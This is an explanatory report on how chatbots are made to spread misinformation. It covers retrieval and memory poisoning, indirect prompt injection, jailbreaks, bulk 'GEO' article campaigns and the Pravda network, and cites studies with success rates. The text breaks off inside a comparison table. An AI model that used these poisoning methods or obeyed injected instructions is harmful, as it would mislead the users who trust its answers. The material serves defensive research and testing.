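# How adversaries make commercial AI chatbots produce misinformation, and how defence organisations test for it

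## When is a chatbot's false answer a security problem?

A commercial AI chatbot is an online service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People now ask these services things they used to look up or ask a colleague, and some of the answers are false. Some false answers are accidents, but others occur because someone deliberately caused them by tampering with something the chatbot draws on.

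Misinformation is false or misleading content of any origin. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), also defines it "regardless of intent". Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody makes or spreads on purpose. A chatbot can serve disinformation in two ways. An outsider can cause it to mislead an innocent user, or a user can get it to write falsehoods and then spread them. The survey names the model's role in each case. The model is a "victim" when it reaches a wrong verdict because somebody poisoned its evidence (the survey applies this mainly to fact-checking systems), and an "attacker" when it writes fake news to order.

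### Errors that nobody caused

A falsehood that the model produces unaided is usually called a hallucination. Hallucinations result from how companies build these models. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, a 2023 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C and Paul J explain that a training program analyses how words relate to one another in a huge body of text, mostly from the open internet, and turns those relationships into probabilities. This procedure does not check sentences against facts. Where the training text has little on a subject, the model still produces fluent sentences, but they may be entirely made up.

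Such errors cause damage even without an adversary. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave travellers wrong information. The entry also mentions legal cases that ChatGPT made up, which caused trouble in court.

Some false answers are neither pure invention by the chatbot nor the result of deliberate tampering. A chatbot may repeat a web page whose author made an honest mistake or forgot to update it. A leading question can also mislead a model, which is why David C and Paul J called the models of 2023 "often gullible". Neither case is an attack, because the person who caused the false answer did not intend to. Attackers can also exploit errors they did not cause. In one OWASP scenario, they look for the names of software packages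 that coding assistants often invent, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for programmers to install them.

A user who reads a wrong answer usually can't tell which of these happened. An audit, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to live chatbots and score the answers, can reveal a high error rate but not its cause. To find the cause, the researchers have to look at the pages the chatbots cited, or compare the results with those for questions that no propagandist cares about. In red teaming, the cause is known because authorised testers, or programs working for them, act as the attacker. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced the false or forbidden output. This shows what an attacker could do, but very little about how often anyone does it.

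### What goes into an answer

The model is one part of a larger product, the platform, and several other parts shape what the user finally reads.

The training data supplies general knowledge and habits of phrasing. Its size matters for security because nobody can read it all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The parameters are the numbers that make up the trained model and turn incoming text into outgoing text. They stay the same until somebody trains the model again. Most companies keep them private, but anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model.

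The company running a chatbot writes a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It sets the tone, the permitted subjects and perhaps the preferred sources. Retrieval fetches web pages or documents when the user asks a question, so the answer can include facts newer than the training data. Memory carries notes from earlier conversations into the current one. Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that screen the user's message or the draft answer and block what they classify as harmful.

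Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot in January whether the ferry to the fictional island of Tarnholm runs on Sundays. The ferry company's timetable lists no Sunday service.

The question passes the input filter, as nearly any question about a ferry would. The platform then combines it with the system prompt and anything stored in memory about this visitor. Somebody with access to the settings could add a false line about Sunday sailings to the system prompt, and every customer who asked about them would get the false answer. A false note in memory would affect only this visitor, but it would keep affecting the answers they get in later conversations. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, states that a malicious instruction in stored memory affects every later conversation that reads from the store.

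Next the platform searches the web. Few people write about Tarnholm, so the subject is a data void, meaning that reliable pages are so scarce that a handful of bad ones can dominate the results. An attacker who publishes three pages announcing a new Sunday service may supply most of what the model reads. Or the attacker could tell the model what to reply through indirect prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf. A defence against one attack may not stop the other, because false pages misinform the model, while a hidden instruction works only if the model obeys it.

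If the search finds nothing, the model answers from its training, so an attacker needed to act months earlier. Data poisoning is placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. A related tactic, LLM grooming, is publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it; the attacker needn't know which. Someone who can alter the model's parameters directly could also retrain it to give the false answer. Finally, an output filter checks the reply. A filter that looks for harmful text lets through a sentence saying that boats leave hourly from nine, because the sentence looks harmless.

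Much of this exposure arises because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The system prompt, the user's question and the text of a third party's web page all arrive as one stretch of text, with no hard barrier between instructions to follow and material to read. The researchers compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that somebody typed into a form meant for names or dates.

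### Who can interfere, and who is deceived

The outsider can only publish material, and needs no account with the chatbot company or knowledge of how the model works. The attack requires only a web page that the platform may fetch or a developer may collect for training. It deceives the user who asked the question, who did nothing wrong and may never see the page. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to alter material that a model will read "resource control", and note that indirect prompt injection often harms the user.

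An attacker who is the chatbot's own user knows that the output is false. The people deceived are those who read it afterwards, such as islanders who find a convincing but fake notice that the ferry has closed. If the model refuses to write the notice, the attacker may try a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model breaks rules it was trained to follow. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can instead retrain it until it stops refusing.

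The operator runs the platform and controls its settings. An insider is an employee or contractor with access to those settings. Either can mislead every user at once, on any subject. An insider who acts without permission also deceives the employer.

| Part of the platform | Outsider who can only publish | User who types requests | Operator or insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishes pages that developers may collect | May influence later training, where the company trains on conversations or user ratings | Selects or alters the data |
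| Trained model | Can't touch a private model; can offer a tampered one for download | Can retrain an open-weight copy | Can retrain or replace it |
| System prompt | Can't edit it; may override it with a hidden instruction | May override it with a jailbreak | Writes it |
| Retrieval | Publishes false pages or pages with hidden instructions | Can supply false documents | Chooses which sources to search or exclude |
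| Memory | May get a false note stored through a hidden instruction | Can fill their own account with false notes | Can edit stored notes, if the system permits it |
| Filters | Words a page so that it looks harmless | Rewords a request until it passes | Loosens, tightens or removes them |
| **Who is deceived** | **The user who asked** | **People who read what the user spreads** | **All users, and the employer if an insider acts alone** |

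The positions overlap more in practice than the columns suggest. An outsider who hides an instruction in a web page is trying to gain an operator's powers without having that access. A user who posts model-written falsehoods on the open web becomes an outsider to every other chatbot that reads them.

### Integrity

Security specialists classify an attack by the property of the system that it damages. An attack on availability stops people from using the service, so the chatbot no longer answers questions about Tarnholm. An attack on privacy extracts something secret, such as the visitor's home address. An attack that makes the chatbot give false answers damages its integrity. In ordinary computing, integrity mostly means that nobody has altered data without permission. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation for generative AI more broadly, as interference that forces a system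 "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker.

A false answer has to meet both parts of that definition. A hallucinated Sunday sailing meets only the first, because the chatbot has failed at its job but the error serves nobody's plan. The three false pages about Tarnholm meet both, even though the attacker changed only their own website and left the company's files, model and system prompt untouched. A company that checks only for unauthorised changes to its servers would miss this attack.

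The definition fits the other two positions less well. NIST's catalogue has a separate category that covers the user who wants falsehoods to spread, misuse enablement, in which the attacker circumvents the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. So if a model has no rule against writing fake ferry notices, a user who asks it for one hasn't attacked anything, however much trouble the notice causes.

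Misinformation ordered by the chatbot's operator is even harder to classify. A system that misleads people on its owner's instructions is meeting its intended objectives, so it is doubtful that its integrity has been compromised in NIST's sense, though the user is just as badly misinformed. An insider who acts against company policy is a clearer case of an integrity violation. But permission to edit the system prompt is not among the four capabilities that NIST's catalogue says an attacker of generative AI may have, which are control of training data, control of outside resources, control of the model's parameters, and the ability to send queries. The catalogue also doesn't cover conventional attacks on the surrounding platform, which fall under older cybersecurity schemes.

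### How OWASP and NIST classify misinformation

The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list for developers and security teams, ranks misinformation ninth. The entry describes misinformation as a model producing false or misleading information that appears credible, which can happen without an attacker. Hallucination is a major cause, but biased training data and incomplete information also contribute, and users worsen the problem by trusting the output too much. In one of the entry's two scenarios, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, and patients are harmed.

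Attacks that might produce a false answer have separate entries in the same list. Prompt injection is first, data and model poisoning is fourth, and weaknesses in the databases that support retrieval are eighth. A false answer about the Tarnholm ferry can therefore fall under two entries, one for the result and one for the attack that produced it. The examples in the misinformation entry all concern people whom a model's errors mislead or expose to harm, and none involves a user who requests falsehoods for others to read. A jailbreak for that purpose fits better under prompt injection, which covers user input that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

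NIST's catalogue of attacks treats false answers as a possible goal of an attacker. It has no heading for misinformation and excludes inaccuracy that involves no adversary. In the 2025 edition, for which NIST's page lists no successor, Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect prompt injections that make a chatbot summarise a source wrongly, give an answer the attacker chose or suppress certain sources. They name the spread of "targeted misleading information" as one possible purpose. They also class poisoned retrieval databases as indirect prompt injection, which fits slightly awkwardly when a poisoned page contains a lie but no instruction. NIST covers unaided errors separately, in the generative-AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), under the name confabulation, which BABL AI's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* summarises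 as the generation of false or misleading information.

A developer who uses only one of these schemes will have gaps in their defences. NIST's attack catalogue offers no help with the Air Canada problem. OWASP's misinformation entry lists retrieval first among its remedies, but retrieval is also the part of a chatbot that an outsider can most easily reach. OWASP specifies "trusted external databases" of verified information, but a commercial chatbot that searches the open web may retrieve unverified pages.

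In August 2026 OWASP moved misinformation up to seventh place on its list and widened the definition to cover false output that influences an automated workflow as well as a person, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For the first time, the compilers also checked their community's votes against recorded incidents. According to Invicti, they gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. Misinformation ranked near the bottom by votes but near the top by incidents, the widest gap for any entry. Prompt injection ranked first by votes but would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone.

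The compilers attribute the low count for prompt injection to strong defences. They may be right, but the count would also be low if few people attempted the attack or if victims didn't notice it. Attacks that cause misinformation may also be missing from the count, because someone who reports a false answer can seldom trace it to a planted page or a hidden instruction, and an untraced attack is likely to be recorded as an ordinary mistake.

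## Can someone change a chatbot's answer by publishing a web page?

Yes, and one page can be enough on a subject that hardly anyone writes about. On subjects with more coverage, the attacker must do more, such as add text to a page that chatbots already use or pay for hundreds of articles, and the results are less reliable. The difference comes from how a chatbot with web search puts an answer together.

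### From question to answer

The platform first turns the user's question into search queries. When the visitor asks about Sunday ferries to Tarnholm, the platform might search for the winter timetable and then for the name of the ferry company. The wording of these queries can change each time, and outsiders never see it, so an attacker has to write a page that covers the subject rather than one that matches an exact phrase.

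A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the platform keeps some of them, perhaps only a few. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) logged the searches of three open-source research programs, which retrieved an average of 6 to 28 different pages per question.

The model then receives passages from those pages, rarely the whole text. Sometimes it gets only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words, because sites such as Reddit block direct downloads. When more text was available, one of the three programs kept 4,000 words in total. Another divided each page into pieces of about 1,000 characters and kept the three closest in meaning to the section it was writing. A false sentence in the discarded text has no effect on the answer.

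Where the false text appears can also matter. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, a 2026 paper, tested an AI overview, the summary shown above ordinary search results. The overview cited a result when the false text was in its snippet but left the result out when the text was in its title. The testers had tuned their snippets against the same overview system, so other systems may respond differently.

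The model writes its answer from these passages and from what it learned in training. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, compares the attack to giving the model a reading room full of doctored material. He says the model may present a claim as a consensus if many pages repeat it in a tidy format. The platform then adds citations, which show where a claim came from but not whether it is true.

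For the attack to work, the platform has to retrieve the false passage and the model has to use it. Zhang and colleagues express the share of answers that repeat the claim as the share of runs that retrieve the planted text, multiplied by the share of those runs in which the model repeats the claim. In their tests, no answer repeated the claim unless the program had retrieved the planted text.

A data void, such as Sunday ferries to Tarnholm, lowers both hurdles, because the platform will probably retrieve a planted page and little in the other passages will contradict it. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that Nick Koudas, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Wall Street Journal that unverified search results easily sway AI on subjects where it lacks expertise. BGR also cites a Google figure that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never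 been made before. This suggests that people often ask things no writer had in mind, though it doesn't measure data voids, since a new phrasing may concern a well-covered subject.

### PoisonedRAG

Wei Zou and colleagues developed an early laboratory version of this attack, PoisonedRAG, in 2024. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. It typically converts the question and every stored document into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning, and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. According to a summary of the work by Zhang and colleagues, a small number of malicious texts in the collection could make the system return the attacker's answer to a particular question.

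The result depended on conditions that an outsider often can't meet. The attacker could add documents to the collection, knew which question to target, and faced a system that searched once and answered once. Zhang and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for many private or curated collections. Later laboratory work relaxed some of these conditions. Wei and colleagues list attacks that need no knowledge of the system's internals or that carry over to other questions.

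Anyone can add a page to the open web, but they can't force a search engine to return it. PoisonedRAG left open whether an outsider could get a false page to reach a commercial chatbot, which only tests on live products could answer.

### The hot-dog experiment

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that he had made up. The other contestants were fictional people and real reporters who had given permission. The article took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not.

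Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, which means getting web pages to rank higher in search results. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview about the experiment, he said his website gets little traffic. He had also published a second article, about fictional traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When his interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers and their skills.

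Germain had chosen a nearly perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's record of search interest in the topic was a flat line. Presumably, no other page ranked journalists this way.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider soon tried to displace him with an article that ranked her first after a later contest, supposedly in Paris. Either Google's AI or ChatGPT (Germain couldn't remember which) still named him as champion. He thinks this was probably because other pages already named him, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. If his guess about this one attempt is right, a correction can add to the pages that seem to support a falsehood.

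The experiment shows that someone with no special access can get a false claim into the answers of leading chatbots within a day. It doesn't measure how often this would work, because Germain tried only two claims, both trivial and without competing sources. A falsehood about a vaccine would have to compete with thousands of reliable pages. Claude's result is hard to interpret, since it may have rejected the page as unreliable or may never have retrieved it. Hardly anyone would have seen the false answers by chance, because nobody was asking the question.

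Germain also found examples he hadn't planted. Some health answers drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored articles. Google and OpenAI told him they knew of the problem and were working on it. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google has since revised its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

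*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an October test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools already cite. Four English-language tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed. This difference fits the data-void explanation, because an invented concept has no competing pages, but the attempts may also have differed in other ways.

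### A comment on somebody else's page

An attacker can add a comment to an existing useful page instead of trying to outrank it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. They had noticed that different searches on a subject kept returning the same few discussion threads and videos. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker who finds such a page doesn't need to guess what the user will ask.

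The researchers used 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as antivirus software, dating apps, restaurants and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. They picked subjects where people rely on online discussions and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general. The three agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, used Google's search results and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini.

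To avoid planting falsehoods on the real web, the researchers altered the search results before the agent received them. Their software added about 13 words praising a fictional product or business to the snippet for the page they had picked, but only when that page appeared in the results.

| One altered page per subject | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
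| Reports naming the fictional item, among those runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports naming the fictional item, among all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives the success rate from the middle row, 38–51%, which excludes runs where the page never appeared. The attacker's overall success rate was 22–37%. Altering three pages per subject instead of one raised the overall rate to 33–46%.

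These figures assume that the search snippet would contain the attacker's words, which might not happen if they were in a comment deep in a long thread. In a second test that avoided this assumption, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The added text made up at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved. With three altered threads per subject, 18–31% of all reports still named the fictional item.

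Success also depended on the subject. When STORM retrieved the altered snippet, it recommended a fictional roadside-assistance service in every report and a fictional cryptocurrency in none. The researchers suspect that an unknown roadside-assistance service does not stand out in a discussion of alternatives, whereas an unknown cryptocurrency looks doubtful. When researching supplements for muscle growth and weight loss, the agents rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice, so the attacker had no good page to target.

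Zhang and colleagues returned to supplements after an early draft of their paper became public and forum moderators reported real attempts of this kind. They asked Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from forum posts about compounds with little evidence behind them. It recommended a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10%. That rate is lower than for most of the other subjects, but people who follow bad advice about supplements can be hurt.

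The researchers attacked neither ChatGPT nor Google's AI search, because they would have had to publish falsehoods where real users could find them. Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. Antipov (2026) titled his article *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"). 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described deep-research agents as the tools that Google's AI search and ChatGPT use to retrieve web content.

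The researchers instead counted citations. User-written pages, including YouTube videos, made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. Google's tool looks more exposed to manipulation through such pages. OpenAI's may be hard to influence through Reddit posts, unless it retrieves user-written pages without citing them.

The researchers also did not test how long a planted comment would last. A moderator might delete it before a search engine indexed it. According to Antipov, Reddit responded that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a person is behind them.

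### The trade in AI recommendations

Companies already pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to get them mentioned in AI answers. Some of this work is legitimate, such as rewriting a company's website so that a model can easily find the facts. In China people call the abusive form "poisoning", which means flooding the web with false information until it looks like a consensus.

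Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital-culture industry association in Beijing, described a typical job to Beijing Youth Daily. The agency and its client choose which chatbots and keywords to target, and the agency plans articles and where to publish them. It questions the chatbots before and after publishing them. If the client was missing from the first answers and appears in the later ones, the agency considers the job basically done. Many clients are smaller brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Sellers of health products and cosmetics are especially keen because their profit margins are high.

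ChatGPT has relied heavily on the kinds of pages that such agencies produce. In a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, it drew on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time when asked for recommendations, according to BGR. The researcher rated a third of those sources as low-authority.

In March 2026 China Central Television demonstrated the abusive form in a consumer-rights broadcast. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used special software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. This was harder than Germain's task, because many real wristbands compete for the same recommendation. But it was a demonstration for television, so it doesn't show how many such attempts fail.

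Researchers at Lasso Security, an AI security company, put a false medical claim on a normal-looking website. They used ordinary GEO techniques, with no hidden instructions for the model (Underhill, 2026, *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*). *Mapping the Attack Surface* (CloudTweaks, 2026), an interview with Lasso's Eliya Saban, reports that in some cases the claim appeared in AI answers 98% of the time. This is the company's own figure for its most successful cases, not an average.

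The planted material needn't look like advertising either. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, used 1,000 web articles and 60 fictional brands to test the effect of adding a single brand mention that fitted the surrounding text. One mention could make a system more likely to retrieve the passage and to name the brand in its answer. Because this was a laboratory test, it can't show how such an article would compete with other pages on the live web.

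In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an active GEO operation. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts that posted about the same clients in a coordinated way, and repeated the process. They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms, examined 1,985 of them in detail, and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to those accounts.

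These accounts have few followers (a median of nine on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles), so their articles depend on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers. The articles have changed to suit these tools. On the main Bilibili accounts, lists and buying recommendations grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants added web search.

In October 2026 the researchers put the shopping questions that these articles target to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% when counting every page that names the client, but some of those pages are genuine press coverage.

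Wenxin was the most exposed. Network accounts had written 18% of the pages it cited, which it found mainly through Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace to a network account. But the researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces to older models, so people using the current apps may see different results.

In another 334 answers, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand outside the network 68% of the time. This doesn't prove that the articles got the clients named, although 52% seems high for a little-known brand. The assistants named clients in at least 79% of answers in five product categories and in at most 17% in four others. Clients that published more were not named more often, and some have independent press coverage that could explain why they appear.

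In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a particular bicycle brand between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of the articles ranked it as the "king" in a supposedly traditional hierarchy of one king and four queens. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road bikes, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the campaign's articles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the campaign brand's title to commercial promotion. Checking Wenxin's citations wouldn't have caught the problem, because the cited pages do contain the claim.

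Planted praise was less effective when an official record contradicted it. The researchers also asked whether a stock-advice company in the network was reliable, and 19 of the 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it.

Whether all this counts as misinformation is debatable. Most of the clients sell ordinary goods, and an article that praises a decent bicycle may be accurate. But paid promotion that looks like independent advice misleads the reader, and Tang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules require advertising to be identifiable even when it is true. Other articles are more worrying, such as a cited page that ranked a supplement first for a "lung-clearing effect" supposedly 87% ahead.

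Companies can also use GEO techniques to attack a competitor. Marketers told Digiday, in *WTF is AI poisoning?*, that companies could plant bad reviews or false claims about a rival on forums and comparison sites, hoping a chatbot will repeat them. Bulk publishing is also used for political purposes, and the best-known case is the pro-Russian Pravda network.

The number of Bilibili accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall after the television broadcast in March, which had used ranked lists as its example, but their headlines changed. The share of promotional articles with ranking headlines fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with headlines built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the accounts were avoiding detection or their clients had started to ask for something different.

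## Have state propaganda networks got their claims into chatbots' answers?

Yes, at least occasionally, chatbots with web search have repeated stories that Russian propagandists made up, and some have linked to the propagandists' pages as sources. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Two teams that questioned leading chatbots within about two months of each other in 2025 got rates of 33% and 5%. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone built these pages to influence chatbots, which can't be determined from the chatbots' answers.

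### The Pravda network

The best-known source of these pages is the Pravda ("truth") network, a group of websites that copy articles and posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), the sites appear to be fully automated and publish nothing original. They have no link to the Russian media outlets of the same name.

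Viginum's first report listed five sites. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted 182 web addresses (*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, 2025). Many redirect to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. Most target a country, but some target speakers of one language, an organisation such as NATO, or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. Most of the non-English sites also have an English version, so the same English article can appear on dozens of them.

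The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled up the average. The counts ranged from 3 articles on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one, so a different ten could have given a very different total. The researchers think their figure is too low because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in one 48-hour period.

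NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then stated the estimate more firmly in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It gave 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024 and wrote that they "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The American Sunlight Project had not counted the articles from 2024, and a test of a few hundred answers can't show that millions of articles reached chatbots' answers.

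Hardly anyone visits these sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, while RT, the Russian state broadcaster's site, has an estimated 14.4 million monthly visitors, according to a figure NewsGuard cites. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

### Was it built for language models?

Because the sites publish so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project proposed that their intended audience is mainly software, such as the programs that index pages for search engines or collect text for training. It coined the term LLM grooming for this. The sites are unpleasant for people to use, with no search box, overlapping pictures, scrolling that often fails, and translation software that writes "BRIKS" for BRICS. The researchers found no sign that the operators were trying to attract more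 readers, although Viginum had found that they used search engine optimisation.

This evidence is circumstantial, and the American Sunlight Project presented its conclusion as a possibility. It also proposed two other motives, which could exist alongside grooming. The operators may want to fill the web with pro-Russian claims so that people keep seeing them, or to show people the same claim from several apparent sources, because repetition makes a claim easier to believe. Wikipedia editors have cited the Pravda network, and people who see its stories there wouldn't show up in the network's visitor statistics.

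The network's launch date is weak evidence that its operators set out to influence chatbots. The researchers date its creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but one of their footnotes says it was founded in early 2022. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, traces the operation back to 2014 and counts more than 5.8 million articles since then. If the earlier dates are right, the operators started before most people had heard of chatbots, though they could have changed their aims later.

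The sites may be poorly designed simply because they are run cheaply and nobody checks them. DFRLab gives a more ordinary motive of reaching a wider audience and getting around sanctions on Russian media. The numbers may also be meant to impress sponsors. Alyukov and colleagues' *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, mentions that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

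The most direct evidence of intent to influence chatbots is a January 2025 speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda there. He told a round table that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites have carried his stories, but NewsGuard cites no evidence that he runs them or that their managers share his plan.

NewsGuard nevertheless wrote that it "has confirmed" that the network aims to influence AI models. Its test measured only how chatbots answered, so it couldn't show why the network published its pages. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest, since a week later it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

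### How often do chatbots repeat the claims?

In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts used three separate prompts for each claim, in which they asked neutrally whether it was true, asked for details as if it were true, and posed as a bad actor who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, gave no answer in 18.22% and debunked the claim in 48.22%.

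Six of the ten chatbots explained why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, though he hadn't banned it. Four repeated a story that soldiers of Ukraine's Azov unit had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited Pravda articles as evidence. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, had staged the video behind that story. These cases are good evidence that chatbots can repeat propaganda from web pages in their answers.

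The 33% figure is weaker evidence of the network's influence. Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda article carrying a false claim, and some chatbots cited such articles while debunking them, so at least 95 of the 151 false responses had no visible link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so they may have used Pravda articles without showing it. But Pravda sites only republish other people's material, so a chatbot could have found the same story on RT. NewsGuard also didn't test false claims that the network had never carried, so nobody can tell from this audit how much difference the network made.

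Chatbots were giving wrong answers about the war before this, often without Russian sources. Makhortykh and colleagues questioned three chatbots in October 2023 about common Russian claims (*Stochastic lies*, 2024). Between 27% and 44% of the answers differed at least partly from three experts' account of the facts. Yet sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references. The researchers suggest that a model may pick up a false claim from a reliable article that quotes it to refute it.

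But counting direct links can understate the network's reach. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network's content on Wikipedia and in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. ISD found links to the network on the websites of the magazines *Jacobin* and *The National Interest*. If a chatbot takes a Pravda claim from one of these sites, it will cite that site rather than Pravda.

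Alyukov and colleagues checked NewsGuard's result in April 2025 and got much lower rates. They used 13 English prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five were based on obscure Pravda stories with names, figures or places too minor for anyone to have checked. They entered each prompt in four separate sessions of each chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 responses.

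Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses, or 8%, but only four of these used the link to support the claim. In about a third of the other 30, the chatbot treated the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports". Only one response identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

These averages hide large differences between products. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its responses. Nearly all of the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot, which means that roughly three in ten of its answers contained one. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, though, Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites in March and switched to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, so either the change was incomplete or it didn't last.

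ISD's own test, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), instead measured how often chatbots cite sources tied to the Russian state. It collected 300 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, covering five subjects connected with the war in five languages. About 18% of the responses cited such a source, but only two links in the set led to the Pravda network.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 |
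|---|---|---|---|
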